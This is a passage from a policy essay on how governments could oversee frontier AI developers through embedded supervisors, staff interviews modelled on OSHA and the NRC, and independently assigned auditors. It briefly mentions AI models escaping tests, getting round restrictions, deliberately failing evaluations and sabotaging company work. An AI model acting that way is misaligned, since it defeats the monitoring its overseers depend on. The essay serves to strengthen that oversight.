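American banks have complained for years about how supervisors use their power. They objected, for example, to the category of "reputational risk", which let supervisors criticise a bank for having customers who might embarrass it. The Fed stopped using the category in examinations in 2025. AI supervisors could abuse their power more seriously. Mehta warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on companies' abilities, demand backdoors or punish a developer that had fallen out of political favour.

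Too many restrictions on supervisors can also be dangerous, as the demand for extra proof at Silicon Valley Bank showed. A reasonable compromise would let supervisors ask for information freely but require them to give written reasons before stopping a company from doing something. The company could appeal, but in an emergency the order would stay in force during the appeal.

#### Its scope could keep growing

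Once a government has supervisors with access to the leading AI companies' systems, politicians will want them to look into privacy, discrimination, children's use of chatbots and much else. These are real problems, but supervisors who work on them will have less time to find out whether a model can escape. Wills wants the law to define supervisors' scope clearly and leave other subjects to other regulators. This limit may be hard to maintain, because voters worry more about harms they can already see.

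#### Companies could still hide things

Supervisors depend on the company to organise its information, and even 20 of them can't read everything that thousands of employees and AI agents write. Staff can also talk where nobody keeps a record. Since late 2021, American regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to keep records of business messages, many of which employees had sent from personal phones. An AI law could require staff to discuss safety decisions on company systems, but it couldn't stop them from talking in person.

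#### The cost

Placing a team of 20 supervisors at each of five developers would take 100 people. If each cost $400,000 a year, including equipment and support, the total would be $40 million a year. The companies could pay this through fees, as large banks do for much of their supervision. The larger drawbacks would be harder to express in dollars. Supervisors would take up the time of a developer's best safety researchers, and their access would give hackers another way into its systems. Governments would also struggle to hire enough people with the right skills, as they would for resident inspectors.

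## Could officials learn of risks by interviewing staff?

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues propose that a government agency regularly interview employees of frontier developers. Researchers are often among the first to notice a new ability or a warning sign in a model. If they notice it outside a formal safety test, the company may have no duty to report it.

The interviewers would come from an agency such as CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, or the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. They would talk to researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month, about the models' most impressive abilities, how much AI is speeding up the company's research, which abilities are most worrying for national security, and the company's safety plans and culture.

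A second 2024 paper by Wasil and others, *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews*, is about the method. In a semi-structured interview, the official works from a list of questions but can follow up on anything interesting. Using the same list each time lets officials compare answers between companies and from month to month.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a scenario in which interviews could help. A company plans to publish a model's weights. Some of its scientists fear that people will bypass the safeguards and use the model to make biological weapons, but the executives side with colleagues who disagree. Nobody has broken a law and the model has passed its safety tests, so the company has little to report. An official who interviewed those scientists could learn of the dispute while the government still had time to act.

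### Being asked instead of coming forward

Answering an official's question is easier than whistleblowing, which requires an employee to decide that a danger is serious enough to justify the personal risk of reporting it. The official starts the conversation and questions everyone in the same role, so an interview doesn't mark anyone out as a troublemaker. Employees can also mention half-formed worries that they would never risk their careers to report.

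Some employers may try to stop staff from contacting officials. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest regular in-person interviews as a way around this.

Interviewees may also reveal a problem without meaning to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, points out that a group of employees may agree to lie but struggle to do it convincingly. Honest employees can also reveal a problem unintentionally when each knows only part of it. For example, one engineer may know that an agent has a new permission, while another knows that the monitoring doesn't cover it. An official who talks to both can put these facts together.

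### Inspectors who already question staff alone

For more than 50 years, a US statute has let workplace safety inspectors "question privately" any employer or employee during an inspection (OSHA, *Inspections, Investigations, and Recordkeeping*).

Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, inspectors interview non-managers alone whatever the employer prefers, and a manager who tries to sit in is interfering with the inspection. Inspectors tell employees that the law protects them from retaliation and leave a business card in case employees think of something later. They also ask whether anyone had advance notice of the inspection and changed the workplace because of it.

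Employees can refuse an OSHA interview, end it or forbid a recording, according to National Law Review's *No. 3 of 10 Things Every Employer Should Know About OSHA*. OSHA can subpoena them if it needs the evidence.

Even with these rights, some workers are afraid to talk to inspectors. In 2017, GAO found that meat and poultry workers might be reluctant to contact OSHA because they feared retaliation, although retaliation is illegal. Claims Journal (2017) reported that OSHA usually interviews workers on site, where they can't stay anonymous. Workers at plants in five states told GAO that they were afraid to speak up and that getting to a bathroom was a problem. GAO recommended that OSHA gather more information about bathroom access, for instance by asking workers during inspections, and OSHA has since carried out the recommendation. The follow-up also mentions off-site or off-shift interviews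 for workers who fear retaliation.

Nobody can count the interviews in which a worker knew of a hazard and kept quiet, so we don't know how often OSHA's interviews fail. But the evidence from the meat plants suggests that a legal right to speak privately achieves little if the whole factory can see who is being interviewed.

Federal radiation protection rules also let Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors consult workers privately. The agency uses interviews to find out what workers know and whether they feel free to speak. When its teams periodically check how each plant finds and fixes faults, they talk to staff individually and in focus groups. They ask whether people would report a safety concern and whether they know of anyone who suffered for reporting one.

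In 2016, the NRC concluded that control room operators at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee did not feel free to raise concerns, and wrote to the plant's owner about a "chilled work environment". Even without identifying a specific fault, such a finding gives officials reason to be more sceptical of everything else the plant reports, since bad news may not be reaching the people who write the reports.

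Interviews can't reveal what nobody knows, such as the hole in the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse. But some staff there knew that the company hadn't cleaned off all the acid in 2000, and an official who asked the people doing the cleaning might have found out.

### The terms of an interview

#### Voluntary or compulsory?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, 11 of whom worked or had worked at a frontier company. The interviewers kept participants anonymous, let them skip questions and let them review their quotes before publication. Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 17 expected companies to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities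 for internal or government use.

So some AI researchers will discuss sensitive subjects with a stranger, but only 14% of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed. A government might persuade more people, but it would still hear only from those who wanted to talk. Volunteering would also make them stand out, because a manager who learned that two of 40 engineers had agreed to meet officials would be suspicious of both.

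The best arrangement is probably a law that requires the company to release its staff for interviews and requires the staff to attend, but lets them decline to answer any question. Nobody could then infer anything from a colleague's attendance.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends interviewing staff in neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that developers periodically send staff to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that its length wouldn't reveal who had a lot to say.

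#### Who else is in the room?

An employee should be able to have a personal lawyer in an interview, but not the company's. OSHA follows roughly this rule for non-managers but allows managers to have a company representative or lawyer with them, as National Law Review's *No. 2 of 10 Things Every Employer Should Know About OSHA* (2024) explains. If the company's lawyer claims to also represent an employee, OSHA treats this as a potential conflict of interest and has inspectors ask the employee whether the lawyer represents them.

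An AI law would need to define "manager" narrowly. Many senior researchers lead small teams, so a broad definition would let a company have its lawyers sit in on interviews with most of the people worth talking to.

#### Confidentiality agreements

Employees won't say much to officials if they think doing so would break a contract. Federal nuclear rules prohibit employment agreements that would stop or discourage staff from giving safety information to the NRC, and an AI law could do the same. It would also have to cover trade secrets. Existing federal law protects a person who confides a trade secret to an official to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but a routine interview may not involve a suspected violation, so the protection might not apply.

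Companies would reasonably want to limit what officials can ask. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes an agreed scope for the questions and a way for companies to learn from their employees if interviewers press them for company secrets. The second proposal is risky because a company that can ask employees about the questions will be tempted to ask about their answers too.

#### Protecting people in small teams

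OSHA promises employees confidentiality only as far as the law permits, and warns them that their names may be disclosed in court. It can withhold the contents of a statement that would identify the person who made it, for example by revealing their job title or work area. In a team of six, almost any useful detail would identify the speaker.

Officials should therefore avoid taking an employee's complaint straight to the company. Instead, they could use the complaint to decide which records to demand, and make the request broad enough to cover several teams. For instance, if an engineer mentions an abandoned test, they could ask for every test the company abandoned that quarter. OSHA's inspectors normally write up an interview as a first-person statement and encourage the employee to sign it, because they may need the statement to prove a violation. For routine interviews at AI developers,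 it would be safer to keep notes and store them separately from names.

### What to ask

Good questions ask about particular events, since a general question such as "is the company safe?" invites a general answer. An official might ask a researcher:

1. What is the most impressive thing you have seen an internal model do since our last visit?
2. How much longer would your work last week have taken without AI?
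3. Which ability of the current models worries you most, and who else knows about it?
4. Has a model recently got round a restriction or done something that nobody asked it to do?
5. Has anyone dropped, shortened or postponed a safety test, and why?
6. Which recent safety decision caused the most disagreement, and what did the losing side argue?
7. Here is what the company told us about your area of work. Is anything wrong or missing?
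8. If you thought a launch was dangerous, whom would you tell, and what would happen to you afterwards?

Several of these follow the four subjects that Wasil and colleagues suggest. The seventh adapts the idea in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that employees check the parts of a company's declarations that concern their own work. It may be the most useful of the eight, because an employee who doesn't know that the company has misled the government may still spot a false statement.

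Officials could also ask the last question in an anonymous yearly survey of all staff. If the share who say they would report a concern fell suddenly at one company or department, officials could visit it next. They would need to treat good results with caution, because people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to say so in a survey.

### How many people to interview

Suppose that a share *p* of the staff know of a concern, and officials interview *n* people. The chance that a given interviewee doesn't know of it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that at least one of them knows is:

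1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This assumes that officials pick people at random from a large staff and that everyone who knows of the concern is candid. If some are not, the chance of hearing about it is lower.

| Share of staff who know | 10 interviews | 30 interviews | 60 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 70% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | More than 99% |

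Thirty interviews are enough to pick up a concern that is fairly common among staff, but will probably miss one that only a few people know about. If 5% of staff know of a concern and all of them would mention it, officials have a 79% chance of hearing about it in 30 interviews. If only half of them would mention it, the chance falls to 53%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counted the contributors that developers named for some older models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If six of 287 people had watched an agent escape from a test, officials who interviewed 30 of the 287 at random would reach at least one of the six about half the time. But if all six belonged to a team of 20, officials could reach them all by interviewing the whole team.

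Officials should therefore interview everyone in a few sensitive roles, such as those who test models for dangerous abilities, monitor agents or protect the weights, plus a random sample of other staff. A company could leave employees it doesn't want interviewed off the list it gives officials. The same study suggests catching this by checking the list against sources such as researchers' publications and social media.

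### Would the answers be worth anything?

Companies would prepare their staff for interviews. Conn Maciel Carey's *OSHA Inspection Toolkit* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, describes the role of an "interview representative", who prepares employees for interviews. Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, advises employers in *Preparing for an OSHA Interview Under the Current Administration* to offer preparation to non-managers and to consider having a lawyer at every interview and preparation session. It expects OSHA to resist having the lawyer at interviews.

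Some preparation is harmless, such as telling staff that nobody will be punished for giving an interview, which Fisher Phillips also recommends. Officials can make rehearsal harder by giving little notice of who will be interviewed, asking about specific events and comparing answers. Bank supervisors make similar comparisons when they ask several managers the same question. If five people describe a disputed launch in the same words, officials have reason to ask for the minutes of the meeting about it.

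Loyalty is a harder problem. Employees may believe in the company's mission, like their colleagues and own shares that would lose value if a launch were delayed. They could mislead an official without lying, because people easily persuade themselves that a problem is minor. A company that wanted to hide something could also restrict knowledge of it to a small, loyal group. Interviewing everyone who leaves a safety team would help a little, since they no longer have a job to protect, but many would still own shares.

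Interviews will also produce rumours. An employee may mishear a colleague, resent a manager or hold a pessimistic view that others with the same evidence reject. The people Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about basic questions, such as how soon AI might start improving itself. Officials should therefore treat an interview as a lead, and confirm the claim from logs, documents or a test before penalising a company. They also need someone who understands the answers. Wasil and colleagues worry that a senior official may not see why a model that speeds up AI research is a national security matter, and may dismiss the warning.

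The most serious objection to interviewing staff is that it could discourage internal debate, and this harm could outweigh the value of what the government learns. A safety team works well when its members can make a bad argument, exaggerate a risk or change their minds without consequences. If they think officials will hear about every dispute, they may argue less, and managers may invite fewer people to the meetings where they make decisions.

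The law could reduce the chilling effect on internal debate by barring the regulator from treating disagreement as evidence of wrongdoing, and interviewers could help by asking what the arguments were but not who made them. A regulator should worry more about a company whose staff never disagree about safety than about one whose staff argue constantly. Some chilling effect still seems likely, which is a good reason to start with a few interviews and observe how they affect debate.

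Interviews may also become less useful over time. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will be needed to build a model, and fewer will know what it can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that some people would remain as leaders, overseers and data centre staff, but officials would have far fewer people to interview.

### Does any government do this now?

The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on written filings, and the EU's powers to request information and test models don't explicitly include questioning staff. The American and British testing centres can talk to a developer's engineers only if the company cooperates. The publicly known examples of staff interviews are one-off studies, though a government could be holding regular private interviews without announcing it.

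The closest American example is a report that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI, a small consultancy. Perrigo (2024) wrote in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that the report found significant safety concerns among workers at some leading AI companies. One of the report's authors said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". In Britain, AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) drew on interviews with experts about what still prevents AI from automating most cognitive work. Such interviews are useful for forecasting, but they differ from asking a company's staff about recent problems there.

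Regular interviews would need few new tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such interviews as highly feasible, even for international inspectors, and estimates that setting them up would take less than a year.

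## Who should audit AI developers, and who should choose the auditor?

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise does not stop each company from choosing and paying its own auditor, and agreeing with it on what to examine. A field experiment in India found that auditors hired on such terms routinely reported illegal pollution as legal, but reported far more honestly when someone else chose and paid them.

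### Three jobs called an audit

A **compliance audit** checks whether a company does what it promises in its safety framework. If the company promises to test a model for biological weapons risks before staff start using it, the auditor looks for the test, its date and the name of whoever approved the result.

A **model evaluation** measures what a model can do or tends to do. It can reveal a danger that nobody at the company has noticed, but it can't show whether managers will act on it.

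**Internal audit** is a permanent function inside a company. It checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers who run those controls. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that internal audit is standard at listed companies and financial firms. The head of internal audit can use employees, outside specialists or both. Internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access all year round, so they may see more than a visiting auditor does.

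Internal audit could help most when managers have rejected a concern. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised worries about model security months before the Hugging Face breach, and that the company ignored them. An internal auditor could have taken those worries to the board. The government still wouldn't have heard about them, because internal auditors work for the company.

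| Type | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Has the company kept its promises? | Dangers that the promises don't cover |
| Model evaluation | What can this model do? | Models the evaluator never receives, and what managers do with the results |
| Internal audit | Do the controls work, and does the board know if they don't? | Problems the board itself would rather ignore |

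### What companies promise, and what auditors see

A compliance audit is only as demanding as the framework it checks against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could already have written much better frameworks.

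Independent oversight was one of the weakest areas. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the best, Microsoft, scored 50%. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial process for outsiders to verify that their security was good enough, and each scored 25%. All 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

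These scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. But many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and an auditor can't show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. A company could pass its audit every year while weakening the commitments it is audited against.

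*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025. Most evaluators had only the access ordinary customers have. They usually tested a model once, although developers often changed it afterwards. They worked under confidential contracts that gave developers considerable influence over timing, scope and publication. The survey found no outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture.

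Some reviews went deeper. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR saw the unredacted version of one safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception. They rate METR's review among the first audits to reach level one, recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible. An audit today can therefore help an honest company find its mistakes, but it probably won't expose managers who hide things carefully.

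Many of the paper's more than 40 contributors are from organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from wider auditing. This is a reason for caution about the paper's recommendations, but a weaker reason for caution about its unflattering account of current practice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, commits each company to four layers of control:

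- **Internal controls** that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **An "independent external auditor or evaluator"** that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
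- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duty, and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line in the text that leaves room for making the steps law later. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord.

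The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed some with the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
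| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The board meeting is only an aim, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before there is much to audit, because the companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

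The accord still improves on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, because six companies have now promised both an internal and an external check. But the accord's wording limits what the external check can achieve. An auditor who confirms that controls are "operating as intended" confirms only that they do what the company designed them to do, even if the design is weak.

The accord also doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it leaves open who is qualified to do the audits and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the gap is clear from the accord's text.

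The biggest weakness for a government is that the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and the four commitments don't require anyone to send the report to an official. Even that committee may not be very independent at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

### What the law requires

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. In California and New York, a large developer that makes very little use of outside evaluators need only say so.

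Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company that signed the safety chapter must generally have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its most capable models, including after release. The two main exceptions are for a model similar to another already shown to be safe, and for a company that looked for a qualified evaluator in good time, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but couldn't find one. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce.

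The Code also requires each signatory to assign responsibility for checking that its risk management is adequate. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues suggest that internal audit could do this. So the Code requires companies to have outsiders evaluate their models, but lets them use their own staff to check whether they follow their frameworks.

#### Licensed verification bodies

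The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Under the draft, private organisations would need a government licence to check developers as independent verification bodies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the largest developers would face an audit every six months.

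The draft's three-year block on state AI laws could also suspend the Illinois audit duty. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out the general idea of licensing in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Under their proposal, the government decides what results it wants, licenses several private regulators, and requires each developer to buy the services of one. Competition gives the regulators a reason to find quicker and cheaper ways of checking, but also a reason to be lenient, since a developer can switch to another regulator. The government can withdraw a lax regulator's licence, but only if it can tell which regulators are lax. Licensing also leaves open who picks the auditor for a particular company, and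 a developer that can choose among five licensed regulators may choose the most lenient.

Only part of Obernolte's draft has become a bill. In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a stand-alone bill drawn from the longer draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It has five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The bill would set national rules for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

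House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who pays

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

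Their sample was 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one, which worked differently in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
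- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers that would pass.

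Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so incompetence can't explain the earlier false reports. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most. Gujarat's regulator ordered random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

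The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Random assignment alone may not produce the same result. Better reports probably reduced pollution only because they went to a regulator that could close a plant.

The White House accord resembles Gujarat's old system, but it is worse because in Gujarat the regulator at least received the reports, even the dishonest ones.

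#### Would it work for AI?

Some parts of the Gujarat system would transfer easily. A regulator could charge each frontier developer a fee and pay auditors from the pool. If a thorough audit cost $10 million a year, far more than any known assessment has cost, six companies would pay $60 million between them, which is small compared with the billions they spend on computing power.

Repeat checks are harder for AI audits than for chimney emissions, because two experts can read the same evidence about a model's intentions and honestly disagree. A regulator could start by rechecking the parts of an audit that have a definite answer. For instance, government testers could send the same simulated misbehaviour through a company's monitoring and see whether they get the detection rate the auditor reported. They could also pull another 50 alerts and see whether anyone reviewed them.

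Random assignment also works less well with six companies than with hundreds of plants. The same few auditors would repeatedly audit the same few developers and might hope for consulting work or jobs from them later. Random assignment would still stop developers from choosing lenient auditors and governments from choosing political allies.

Developers would object to entrusting their secrets to an auditor they didn't choose, so they should be able to reject one for a specific conflict of interest or security problem, with the regulator deciding whether the reason is good enough. A better objection is that an honest company may choose a better auditor than a lottery would. Anthropic, for example, invited METR in and learned of a serious flaw in its monitoring. But a company that wants to know its weaknesses can still hire its own auditor in addition to the assigned one.

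Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, which lose money if they misjudge a risk. That incentive would work for ordinary losses but is weaker for a catastrophe, because an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. An insurer with $500 million at stake has little financial reason to distinguish an accident that costs $1 billion from one that costs $1 trillion. The paper doesn't recommend any payment model yet, because only a few studies have examined them.

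Politics may be the larger obstacle to assigning auditors rather than letting AI developers choose them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings proved worthless. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead. Congress replaced that plan with a study before the law passed, and the SEC never adopted the plan.

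### What Congress changed after Enron

Most listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, under rules that date largely from the collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001. Enron had been hiding debts for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing it in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, so an honest report could have cost Andersen both fees.

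Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the client still pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are being checked, hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. The auditor can't sell most kinds of consulting to the same client. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or chief financial officer, the audit firm generally can't audit that client for a year.

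Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors. It can register audit firms, set standards for them, inspect their work and punish them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI and say the government should approve its standards.

The board's inspectors still find problems. In about 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick some audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better. The board has also failed to keep some of its inspection plans secret. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because people it had hired from the board obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review.

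The accord's board committee is modelled at least loosely on this system, but without the ban on consulting, the rotation, the waiting period or the inspectors.

### When auditors must tell the regulator

An auditor normally owes the client confidentiality. Financial law in the United States and Britain makes exceptions for serious matters, but the two countries' exceptions work differently.

In the US, an auditor of a listed company who finds a probable illegal act must make sure the board's audit committee knows. If the act materially affects the accounts and the company doesn't deal with it, the auditor reports formally to the full board, which then has one business day to tell the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must tell the SEC by the end of the next business day, even after resigning.

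British law gives the company less control. After regulators closed the fraudulent bank BCCI in 1991, Parliament required auditors of banks to report problems directly to the regulator. The duty now covers auditors of many other financial firms. They must report if they reasonably believe the firm may not survive, or may have broken certain rules in a way that matters to the regulator. An auditor who reports in good faith doesn't breach any duty of confidence.

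In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority fined PwC £15 million for breaking this rule. PwC had audited London Capital & Finance, a firm that sold risky bonds to more than 11,000 people and collapsed in 2019. PwC suspected fraud during the audit because of the client's behaviour. It eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate and approved them, but it never reported the suspicion. The fine was the authority's first on an audit firm, so regulators seldom enforce the duty this way.

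For AI, the British rule is the better model. The American one depends on an illegal act, and a company can run a very dangerous model without breaking any law. An AI auditor should have to alert the regulator within a day or two on finding that:

- the company has told the regulator something materially false;
- a control against catastrophic risk has failed and the company isn't fixing it;
- managers have withheld evidence, narrowed the audit to avoid a subject, or dismissed the auditor over its findings.

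The law would have to override confidentiality agreements and protect the auditor's staff from retaliation. The main objection to a duty to report is that some companies will tell auditors less if the auditors may go to the government. A legal right to see records limits the damage, and the auditor can report a company that suddenly becomes guarded. The duty would also help evaluators who work inside developers' offices, since current proposals have them contact officials only as a last resort.

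### Too few auditors, and nothing settled to audit against

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist evaluation groups and government institutes probably employ only a few hundred people full time on frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff at the end of 2025, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If all the leading developers wanted the deepest audits at once, there would not be enough people to do many of them.

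Large accounting and security firms have far more staff than specialist AI auditors, and they know how to check records, interview managers and document evidence. But few of their staff could tell whether a model was deliberately failing a test. Desai argues that audits need both auditing and AI expertise. The US accountants' professional body has started to combine the two. Its joint offering with the AI Underwriting Company pairs a standard security examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, which seems the quickest way to make a small number of specialists available for more audits.

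The shortage makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid, because the people best able to audit a developer have often worked for one or are people one would want to hire. An evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a former employee may still own its shares. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods both for developers' employees who become auditors and for auditors who join developers. Long waiting periods would exclude many of the most knowledgeable candidates, so for now it might be better to ban auditors from owning shares in any developer they audit, make them disclose past employers, and stop them from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it.

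Relying on a developer for access also creates a conflict of interest, even for unpaid evaluators. The developer may withhold its next model from an evaluator who publishes a harsh report. Assigning auditors by law would largely remove this pressure, since the developer couldn't exclude critics.

The lack of a settled standard will take longer to fix. Financial auditors check accounts against hundreds of pages of accounting rules, while AI auditors mostly have the company's own framework. Regulators could begin with facts any competent auditor can establish, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised before staff used a model, who can access the model's weights, and how many serious alerts went unread. Auditors could give opinions on harder questions separately. They could also state what they did not examine, because readers may otherwise take a clean report on a narrow subject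 as approval of the whole company.

Audits of AI also go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit like the one in Illinois would cover about three releases. They expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest and findings about governance to last longest. A sensible schedule would be to examine a company's decision-making once a year and test its models and monitoring whenever they change significantly. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

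### Private auditors or government examiners?

The argument for private auditors is mostly practical. Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models and to keep up as the models change, while a private group can pay more and rewrite its tests in a week. Brundage and colleagues add that private auditing spreads power over AI among more institutions. That is a serious advantage if officials might use safety findings to punish a company for political reasons.

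Government examiners don't depend on developers for business. They can use classified information, compel evidence and compare every developer's secrets, which competing developers would never allow a commercial auditor to do. Their findings also reach the government without anyone having to decide whether to pass them on. But examiners can have conflicts of interest too, for example if their superiors want a company to succeed for the sake of national prestige.

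Splitting the auditing between private specialists and government examiners looks better than relying on either alone. Private specialists could do most of the work, while the regulator assigned them, paid them from a levy and received their full report at the same time as the company's board. Government examiners would repeat a sample of the audits, handle tests that need secret information, and take over when an auditor suspected that a company was lying. This needs fewer expert officials than examining every company directly, but it still needs some, because a regulator that can't repeat an auditor's test can't tell whether the report is honest.

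## What keeps a regulator independent and competent?

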